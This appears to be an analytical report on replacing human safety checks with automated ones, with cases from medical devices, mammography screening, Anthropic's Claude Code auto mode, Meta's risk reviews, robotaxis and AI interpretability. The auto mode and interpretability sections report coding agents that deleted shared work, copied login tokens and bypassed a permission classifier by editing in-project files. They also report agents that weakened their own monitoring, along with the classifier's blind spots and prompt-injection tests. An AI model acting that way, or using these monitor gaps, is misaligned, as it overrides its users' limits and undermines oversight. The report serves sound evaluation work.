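The FDA has reasonable explanations. Manufacturers have to label most devices with a unique code, but hospitals and insurers seldom record it and the agency cannot require them to, so researchers struggle to find out which patients have which device. The FDA also lacks money for the system, which would cost about $8 million a year. It planned to take $5 million from its existing budget and asked Congress for the other $3 million for 2024, but did not get it. It also proposed using some of the fees that manufacturers pay, which by law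 go mainly towards reviewing new devices, but the industry refused in the 2022 negotiations. The equivalent fees for drugs have supported safety monitoring since 2002.

Critics stress the scale of the harm that may be going unnoticed. GAO cites an analysis, published in 2018 by the journalists' network ICIJ, that linked devices to 1.7 million injuries and 83,000 deaths over ten years. ICIJ's *US government audit identifies challenges in FDA's monitoring of medical devices* counts another 4.6 million serious injuries and 67,000 deaths in reports since then. These figures are hard to interpret because many injuries are never reported to the FDA, a report doesn't prove that the device was at fault, and people with implants are often already ill. Anna Eshoo, one of the two members of Congress who requested the audit, said in a statement carried by Publicnow (2024) that the FDA had to reform its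 tracking of devices and that Congress had to pay for it.

Whether this counts as early removal depends on whether the FDA demanded less evidence before approval because it expected the new system. GAO did not examine that question. The agency does accept some uncertainty at approval in return for later data. A 1997 law requires it to consider whether controls after approval would allow it to ask for less evidence of effectiveness beforehand. It can also order a study as a condition of approval, to learn what was unknown when the device went on sale. RAPS, a society for regulatory specialists, gives long-term performance as an example. There is a good reason to collect such data after approval, because nobody can learn how an implant holds up over 15 years without leaving it in people for that long.

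But that law came 15 years before Congress promised active surveillance of devices, so the promise cannot have been the reason for the law. Nothing on record shows that the FDA dropped a particular test or reviewer because the system was coming. The late surveillance system is therefore a case of deferral. Approving an individual device on condition of a later study is closer to starting a new activity on a promise, and those studies also run late. The FDA's list of the safety studies it has ordered for devices already on sale marks at least six from 2021 to 2023 as delayed, including one on a duodenoscope.

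So far, the data network has helped manufacturers more than it has helped safety monitoring. NESTcc built it to support both applications to sell devices and safety monitoring, and NESTcc's *Latest Clearance Success for Intuitive Powered by NEST Mark* announces that the network has helped Intuitive, a maker of surgical robots, win clearance. This pattern matches the funding, since manufacturers' fees pay for reviews but not for surveillance.

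### A second pair of eyes on mammograms

European guidelines recommend that two people read every screening mammogram, but many countries have too few radiologists to keep this up, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. A useful trial of software as a replacement for one reader has to measure the remaining reader and the software together, because readers can take a missing computer mark as reassurance.

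The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI support in breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to either standard reading by two radiologists or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Radiologists still read every mammogram, with one reading those with low or intermediate scores and two reading those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. About 90% went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

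| Result | AI support | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the detection rates and reports that AI support also cut the radiologists' reading by 44.2%.

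The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between screenings. The readers missed them or they grew quickly, so counting them is a better test of whether a check has weakened than counting the cancers detected. A programme can detect more cancers simply by finding slow ones that would never have caused trouble.

The trial used a form of equal-safety test, which AI support would pass if the researchers could rule out an interval-cancer rate more than 20% above the standard one. The measured rate was 12% lower, and the true difference could plausibly lie between 35% lower and 18% higher, so AI support passed narrowly. An 18% higher rate would mean about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women screened.

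ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI support "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. This goes too far, because a difference of that size could easily be chance. The evidence that AI support found more cancers at screening is much stronger.

The benefit of finding these extra cancers is less clear. Based on the rates, screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. Many of the others would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, offers an optimistic assessment because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding such cancers early should help, but only longer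 follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

### What the trial justifies

MASAI is good evidence for dropping the second radiologist on lower-risk mammograms in a programme like Sweden's, with the software it tested. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the software as Transpara version 1.7.0. A different product, or a much-changed version of this one, would need its own evidence. The trial also could not show how radiologists will read mammograms after ten years of using software that is nearly always right. If they grow complacent, the benefit could shrink.

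It provides no evidence about removing the last radiologist. Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer. Two radiologists and a program read the same mammograms from more than 55,000 women, and the researchers compared different combinations of these readers. Two radiologists found 250 cancers and one radiologist with the program found 261, according to *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence*. The program alone found 2% fewer than the two radiologists, which was within the study's margin. But radiologists still met to decide which women with suspicious images to call back, so the study did not test screening without people.

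Two radiologists and the program together found the most cancers, 269. Once the program is in use, the second radiologist finds eight more cancers among more than 55,000 women. A service with plenty of radiologists might think that worth the second radiologist's time, but one with long waiting lists could probably do more good by having that radiologist examine women who already have symptoms.

### Who has dropped the second reader

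At least one public screening service has stopped using a second radiologist for some mammograms. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* lists Denmark's Capital Region and some clinics in Hungary and the United States as places that use AI routinely. Since November 2021, one radiologist in the Danish region has read the mammograms that the software rates as probably normal, and two have read the rest. Detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings, the number of women called back fell by about a fifth, and radiologists' reading workload fell by a third.

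Those results are encouraging, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The region made the change before results from any randomised trial were available, when most of the evidence came from running software on old mammograms. For the mammograms that lost a reader, the safeguard was removed at installation. The region limited the risk by keeping one radiologist on every image and two on the doubtful ones.

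Other countries have moved more slowly. Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, which is stricter than most nurses' double checks of medicines. Britain also uses two readers, and a trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether software can replace the second. The trial has only just begun, though the headline of Yesil (2026), *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, makes the change sound settled.

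British radiologists welcome the trial, but the Royal College of Radiologists warns in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the software will not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. Training a radiologist takes years, so a health service that cut training places now because it expected the trial to succeed would lose future second readers before it knew whether it needed them.

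## AI systems taking over human approval, review and supervision

The Swedish mammography trial took about five years to show how radiologists performed with AI support. Software companies can replace a human check much faster. In March 2026 Anthropic, an American AI developer, introduced a program that approves or blocks the actions of its coding agent. By August this program had replaced the user's own approval as the default on several plans.

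### Approving a coding agent's commands

Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, are programs that use an AI model to write software and run commands on a computer. They can do damage when they misunderstand a request or try too hard to fulfil it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of internal incidents. One agent deleted shared work after misreading an instruction, and another copied an engineer's login token to a computing cluster.

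Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code originally asked the user's permission before every file change and every command. Anyone who read the request could spot a dangerous command and refuse it. Users accepted 93% of requests, and Anthropic thought many users had stopped reading them.

A careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove inattention. But many users had plainly stopped checking commands. By June 2026, nearly half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written standing rules that let almost any command through, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off.

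The replacement, called auto mode, sorts the agent's actions before they run:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead.
2. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because programmers normally use version control, which records changes and can undo them.
3. Almost everything else, including commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow the action.
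4. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt.
5. If it flags the action, it examines the same information again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
6. The agent has to find another way to do anything the classifier blocks. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that they could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision.

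In March Anthropic published results for each stage. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the quick first stage alone missed 6.6%, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%. Anthropic accepted the extra misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. One safety argument for that choice is that people who are interrupted too often switch the protection off, as many Claude Code users already had.

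The 17% is a rough figure because it represents about nine misses in 52 actions, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Some of the actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so the classifier may have let through dangers that a person had caught. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might take a request to tidy up a proposed change as permission to overwrite the project's history.

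Anthropic said auto mode was a large improvement for people who had switched off all permission requests, but "arguably a regression" for people who read every request carefully.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

Five months later, on 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. The company had set itself the test of whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts".

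Its main evidence was an experiment in which 1,053 professional testers, recruited and paid by a research vendor, did coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

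The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers caught about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not fall. The testers' decline was steeper than that of the volunteers in Mackworth's clock test.

Anthropic's results also suggest that asking the user about every command adds almost nothing to a working classifier. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. Requiring both to approve would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. If people and the classifier failed independently, testers should have caught about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses. They caught six, so the commands that were hard for the classifier seem to have been hard for people too.

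That conclusion applies to the conditions of the experiment, some of which probably made people look worse at reviewing than they are. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and they were paid participants with good reason to keep the task moving. Their job was also badly designed, because they had to approve a long series of mostly harmless requests. When Claude Code presents plans for whole tasks, users reject 39% of them, compared with 3% of individual requests. People may reject plans because they dislike the approach rather than because they see a danger, but the difference suggests that they do read when the question seems worth reading. Anthropic compared auto mode with its existing human check, which was the relevant comparison for its decision. It did not publish a test of a better human check, such as asking people only about the few actions that the quick first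 stage flags.

The commands may also have been easy for the classifier to catch, because a clearly dangerous command unrelated to the user's task is easier to recognise than one that goes slightly too far in carrying out that task. That may be why the classifier missed 11% of them, compared with 17% of the real actions in March, though Anthropic had also improved the classifier in the meantime.

Anthropic supported the experiment with data from real use. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have differed in skill or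 in the work they were doing. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more often for trivial reasons, the auto mode percentage would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

Outside testers looked for weaknesses. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, including on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tried to hijack the agent with instructions hidden in the material it read. All 720 attempts failed against auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the latest models with no safeguard, so the result is stronger evidence about the models than about the classifier.

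### Where the classifier missed 81%

In April, between the launch and the change of default, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), researchers in Hong Kong and Zurich, published a much worse figure in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They tested auto mode on 128 requests that sounded routine but left something unclear. A user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a shared computing cluster where other people had similarly named jobs. The other tasks involved deleting old branches of code, restarting faulty services and clearing stored files.

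The researchers decided in advance which items each request covered. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items it had no permission to touch. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

Of the 115 misses, 51 were actions the classifier never received. When the agent could not find the usual command for a task, it often edited the file in which the system kept its list of jobs or stored objects. Those files were inside the project, so auto mode let the edits through without review. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for program code, which someone can inspect and restore later, but it helps much less when changing a file immediately cancels a colleague's job.

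Even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 64 of the 91 that were not permitted (70%), and it blocked almost a third of the permitted ones. It was better at stopping commands that affected many items than commands that targeted a single wrong item. Ji and colleagues suspect it reacted more to an action's size than to whose property it affected.

| Test | What auto mode had to stop | Share missed |
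|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | 17% |
| Anthropic, March 2026 | 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% |
| Ji and colleagues, April 2026 | 142 unauthorised actions after unclear requests | 81% |
| Ji and colleagues, counting only actions the classifier reviewed | 91 of those actions | 70% |
| Apollo Research, mid-2026, after improvements | Artificial attacks designed to get past the classifier | 7% |
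| Anthropic's study with testers, published August 2026 | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands | 11% |

These figures are compatible because the tests differ so much in difficulty. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden items side by side, and they counted every unauthorised action, including low-stakes ones on a development system. They warn against treating 81% as the miss rate in ordinary use. They tested one model, once per request, in an artificial environment. Another AI model judged the actions, though a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44.

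For ambiguous requests, however, the old check had an advantage that the study with testers could not reveal. The classifier has to infer from the wording which job "my stale job" refers to, whereas the person who typed it already knows. The classifier also doesn't receive the results of the agent's searches, which might show who owns what. A user who reads the command can see at a glance if it targets the wrong job. Nobody has shown how often users catch such errors, since Ji and colleagues did not test people and Anthropic tested them on a different kind of danger. The improvements Anthropic listed in August include checks on where code is about to be sent and whether a command would destroy unsaved work, but none concerns edits inside the project.

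### What kind of removal this was

The classifier had been in use for almost five months, and Anthropic had measured its performance, before it replaced permission requests as the default, so the human check was not removed early. For clearly dangerous commands and for users who approve nearly everything, the change is a good example of removing a human check after its replacement has been shown to work. The published evidence did not establish that the classifier was as good as the user at judging unclear requests, so for those the change is closer to removing the check as soon as the replacement is installed.

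The choice of an average user as the baseline matters because a reviewer who reads every command is far better than average and loses protection under the new default, although one keystroke restores the old mode. *Permission modes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation, warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. But the default applies to those changes too unless the user remembers to switch.

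Anthropic has since extended auto mode beyond what its published tests covered. Later versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when used in a terminal or a popular code editor, with exceptions such as organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy rules. On 22 October Anthropic said auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week. It noted that the figures in its August article were specifically for Claude Code. An assistant that sends emails or edits documents can make different mistakes from one that writes programs, and its users may be better or worse at noticing them.

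A program that supervises AI agents has to keep working even if they interfere with it. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

### Meta's risk reviews

Anthropic published enough information for outsiders to argue about its numbers, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, replaced a larger and slower kind of human review and published no numbers.

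For years, Meta's product teams could not release a new feature until risk assessors had approved it. The assessors asked whether it might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false or violent content. A privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission, in place since 2012, legally required some of this work. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company intended to automate up to 90% of these assessments.

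Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases, an AI system immediately returns a list of risks and requirements for dealing with them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements and releases the feature. People no longer review projects by default. They still review some, such as those with new kinds of risk, but often the product team decides whether to ask for a human review.

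Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people still handled "novel and complex issues", and that it audited the automated decisions. The documents suggested that it might go further, since it was considering automated reviews in areas including AI safety and risks to young people. Meta's Irish headquarters was to continue overseeing products and data in the European Union.

The process expanded in April and May 2025, and the job cuts followed in October. Michel Protti, Meta's chief privacy officer for product, told staff that the company had made progress with automated controls and no longer needed "as many roles in some areas as we once did", according to Futurism's *Risky Business*. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, citing the New York Times, reported that more than 100 people lost their jobs, most of whom had reviewed projects for privacy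 and other risks. Executives were also reportedly frustrated that the team slowed down new products, so the wish for speed may have mattered as much as the new technology.

Former employees objected mainly to who now makes the judgement. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that privacy is not the main thing the company evaluates them on. Meta evaluates them on how quickly they launch products. Krieger also said that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks. An anonymous former executive expected faster launches with less scrutiny to cause more harm.

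Better AI might not fix the weakness this criticism identifies, because the system can only assess what engineers write in the questionnaire. If they do not realise that a feature could expose teenagers' locations, they may not mention it, and the software would have little information from which to detect the risk. An experienced assessor could ask follow-up questions. In Miché and Périnet's terms, the system took over much of the diagnosis, and much of the detection passed to the people who most wanted to launch.

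There are also good arguments for automation. Katie Harbath, who worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, told Allyn and Bond that automated systems could cut duplicated effort and that people can only do a limited amount of work in a given time, but she wanted people to check the systems. A consistent questionnaire may catch routine problems that a tired assessor would overlook. Spending less time on trivial updates also gives assessors more time for dangerous ones, if the company keeps enough assessors.

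Protti claimed in the October memo that automation had produced "more accurate and reliable compliance outcomes". Neither press reports of the memo nor Meta's statement to Allyn and Bond included a figure to support this. Meta had reported in May 2025 that AI models outperformed people in some areas of content moderation, but deciding whether a post breaks a written rule is a different task from predicting how a new feature might go wrong.

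The audits could supply the missing evidence. Meta could have experienced assessors review a random sample of the projects its system has assessed, without seeing the system's decisions, and publish how often they found a serious risk that the system had missed. It could also test the system on old projects whose harms are now known. The critics have no measurements either, and the previous reviewers may have missed a lot, as the Federal Trade Commission's record $5 billion fine in 2019 suggests.

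Based on public information, this is removal at installation, because the system was in service when Meta cut the jobs but nobody outside the company can tell how well it worked. If it does worse than the assessors did, Meta would have to recruit and train reviewers again to undo the mistake. That would be harder than at Anthropic, where a user can restore the old check in a second.

### Taking the supervisor out of the robotaxi

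Robotaxi companies removed the onboard operators, who did the same job as the Uber operator in Tempe. They all kept remote staff who could help when a car could not handle a situation, but those staff can rarely brake in time to avoid hitting a pedestrian.

| Company | When the public could first ride with no staff on board | Safety data the company had published by then |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | October 2020, near Phoenix | A description of its safety methods, with detailed crash data three weeks later |
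| Cruise | February 2022, in San Francisco | Crash and test reports required by California, with a comparison to human drivers 14 months later |
| Tesla | January 2026, in Austin | Crash rates for customers' cars with a driver supervising |

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had been testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat since 2017. The data it released in October 2020 covered 6.1 million miles with trained operators and 65,000 without. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo simulated what the car would have done alone. It counted 47 collisions or other contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated, so the operators had prevented roughly six in ten. Most of the contacts were minor, and Waymo expected none to cause life-threatening injuries.

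This was a clever way to measure a human check before removing it, but it depends on the simulation, including assumptions about how other drivers would have reacted. Waymo later had better evidence. By January 2025 its cars had driven 56.7 million miles without anyone at the wheel, and its researchers calculated that the cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. This strongly supports the decision, but most of the evidence came years later.

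In April 2023, after a million driverless miles, Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, reported that its cars had 54% fewer collisions than human drivers. Six months later, a human-driven car hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. An operator on board might not have avoided hitting her, but would almost certainly have kept the car still afterwards. This fault could not have shown up in Cruise's collision rate, because it affected what the car did after a collision. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

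Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the front passenger seat who could stop the car. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without that employee. The crash rates it had published came from customers' cars, whose drivers were supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary, so they measured the software and the driver together. Tesla had also reported its robotaxis' crashes to federal regulators, as the law required, but withheld the descriptions as confidential, so outsiders could not judge what went wrong or whether the employee made a difference. The consultants who compared train crews for the American railways also had difficulty separating the effect of the technology from that of the person.

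Fatal crashes are too rare for any of the three companies to have proved in advance that its cars would kill fewer people than human drivers. To prove it, a fleet would have had to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash. But companies can count less serious crashes and operators' interventions much sooner, as Waymo did. Tesla ran rides with an employee in the car for seven months and could have published how often that employee had to intervene.

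## Deploying AI ahead of the tools to understand it

Developers release language models whose workings researchers can explain only in part. An employee riding in a robotaxi can see the car drift towards a kerb, but someone using a language model sees only its answers and sometimes its written reasoning, not the arithmetic on billions of numbers that produces them. If developers release these models because they expect better tools for understanding them later, they are relying on a safeguard that has only been promised.

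### What the developers promised

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces its outputs. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet strongly that within five to ten years it would become an "MRI for AI", a scan that could diagnose problems in even very advanced models.

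In the same essay, Amodei wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might exist as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his dates, these systems could arrive about two to nine years before the scan. He was "very concerned" about deploying them without a better grasp of how they work, and called total ignorance of their workings "basically unacceptable". He did not offer the future scan as a reason to go ahead. He wanted more research, and export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of a year or two over China, so that they could use part of it to wait for interpretability. Even a two-year lead would barely cover the shortest gap between the arrival of these systems and the scan.

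OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had set itself a more ambitious deadline. In July 2023 it formed a team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. OpenAI admitted that nobody yet knew how to control such AI. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to products. OpenAI said the research would continue, so it may still be pursuing the July 2027 goal.

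Neither company argued in these statements that it could safely release a current model because a future tool would make up for its faults. Anthropic defends its releases mainly with claims about its current models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the company argued that its models were unlikely to be good at causing harm unnoticed, that their known faults would probably do little harm, and that severe hidden faults affecting a model's behaviour everywhere were very unlikely. It also listed ways it might be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believed. Outsiders with enough access can check these claims now, without waiting to see whether a promised tool works.

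Developers rely more on future tools when they decide what to build than when they decide what to release. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, described safeguards for the next models in detail but left those for later models largely undefined. Anthropic (2026) explained that it had hoped to fill in the details once it knew more about those models, and had hoped that governments would by then help with safeguards too difficult for one company. It rewrote the policy before either hope came true. A developer can therefore sincerely defend each release by pointing to present safeguards while planning models that will need safeguards nobody has invented yet.

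### How far interpretability has come

A language model is a network of simple units called neurons. Researchers hoped each neuron would represent one thing, but most seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. Anthropic and others used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find combinations of neurons that matched clearer concepts. According to Amodei's 2025 essay, they found more than 30 million such combinations in one mid-sized commercial model, including one for hesitation. He thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case they had found at most about 3%.

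Researchers can also trace some of the steps by which a model reaches an answer. If someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". In one exercise, a team at Anthropic gave a model a bad tendency and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Unlike a developer checking a new model, the teams knew there was a fault to find.

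The tools have improved since then. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a better way to read the concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. The earlier method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes inside the model affect its later processing and averages the results over many positions in a text, some of which add a lot of noise. The new version groups similar internal states, makes a separate estimate for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They presented the work as preliminary, and developers cannot infer from an improvement over an older lens what share of dangerous plans the new one would catch.

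Two leading interpretability teams have narrowed their aims. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to work on specific safety problems. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team, whose main aim had been to understand models fully, now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting bad intentions that a model does not put into words.

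Narrower aims may produce a useful tool sooner, just as a doctor can spot a tumour on a scan without understanding the whole body. Anthropic already uses interpretability to investigate real incidents, including cases in which its models attacked outside computer systems. But investigating a known failure is easier than finding an unknown fault before release. To show that it had met its 2027 goal, Anthropic would have to estimate what share of a model's problems its tools detect, although nobody has a complete list of those problems. If "by 2027" means before the year begins, the goal is due within weeks.

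Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (May 2025) that developers should not expect interpretability to be reliable enough by itself. The tools give an incomplete and noisy picture of a model, so a researcher who finds no sign of deception cannot be sure there is none. Nanda thinks other ways of checking a model are also unreliable, and recommends combining several, including interpretability. Looking inside a model probably catches some problems that studying its behaviour misses, and vice versa, but someone has to measure how often both miss the same problem.

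One of those other methods, which developers often use, is to monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. This method is getting weaker. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity may have to make up for the loss.

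This comes close to early removal, but programs now do much of the reading, and the decline seems to be a side effect of more capable models. The companies have not said they accept the decline because better tools are coming. The danger is still similar, because the old check may weaken before anyone has measured its replacement. A developer could apply an equal-safety test by planting faults in a new model and its predecessor, and holding back the new model if monitors catch fewer of its faults.

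### Anthropic drops its implied promise to pause

A frontier safety policy is an AI developer's published rules on which safeguards its models need at each level of capability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. It committed the company to pausing development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level before the required safeguards were in place. Such a rule stops a developer from relying on safeguards it has promised but not yet built.

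On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced that policy. Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance research centre GovAI, compared the old and new versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, writing in a personal capacity.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Required safeguards are not ready | Anthropic implied that it would pause | It makes no such promise |
| Protections against helping people make chemical or biological weapons | In use since May 2025 | Still in use |
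| Security strong enough to stop states from stealing a model | Required at a later capability level | Recommended for the whole industry |
| A model that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | No longer a threshold, though a higher one remains |
| Public information | Reports on individual models | Also an overall risk report every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals |

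The old promise was weaker than many people thought. Since October 2024, a footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent safeguards. In May 2025, just before it activated stronger protections, the company also narrowed its security standard so that its security no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026).

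Anthropic's main argument for the change is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the company conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore dropped the promise in anticipation of a possible conflict between pausing and safety.

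Anthropic found that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies take so long that a more powerful model is available by the time they finish. Some safeguards may also be impossible for any single company to provide. Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was not yet possible and would probably need government help.

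On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but wrote that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, its new policy dropped this ability as a threshold, and the timing looks bad. Anthropic defends the change by saying that thresholds with burdensome requirements gave it an incentive not to admit reaching them. It had also published a sabotage risk report on Opus 4.6, although it had concluded that the threshold did not require one.

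Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, but came to think that honesty about the limits was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They had never expected the company to pause. They valued the risk reports because they also cover models Anthropic uses only internally. They still thought that dropping the promise made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also pointed out that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

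Their preference for honesty is reasonable, but Anthropic had another honest option. It could have kept the promise, prominently stated the exception for reckless competitors, and let an outside body decide when the exception applied. Competitors might still have forced Anthropic to proceed, but it would first have had to convince that body that the exception applied.

The promise Anthropic dropped was a rule rather than a human check, so this was not early removal. The company justified the change by citing competition and uncertainty, not a forthcoming tool. Some human oversight grew stronger. In April 2026 Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports and to veto the reviewers. The change to the strongest security measures is closest to a deferral, but it set no new deadline.

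The roadmap's promised safeguards partly make up for the lost requirements, and its early record is good. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company had until January 2027 to build an internal method at least as good at defeating its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards as the hundreds of outsiders it rewards for trying. It finished in October, ahead of schedule. This was a much smaller promise than an MRI for AI, and Anthropic itself judged whether it had kept it, but the promise did have a clear test.

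### A threshold met by forecast

The remaining research threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI development. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. It is also met if a model could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain.

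Even a numerical threshold is hard to apply. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

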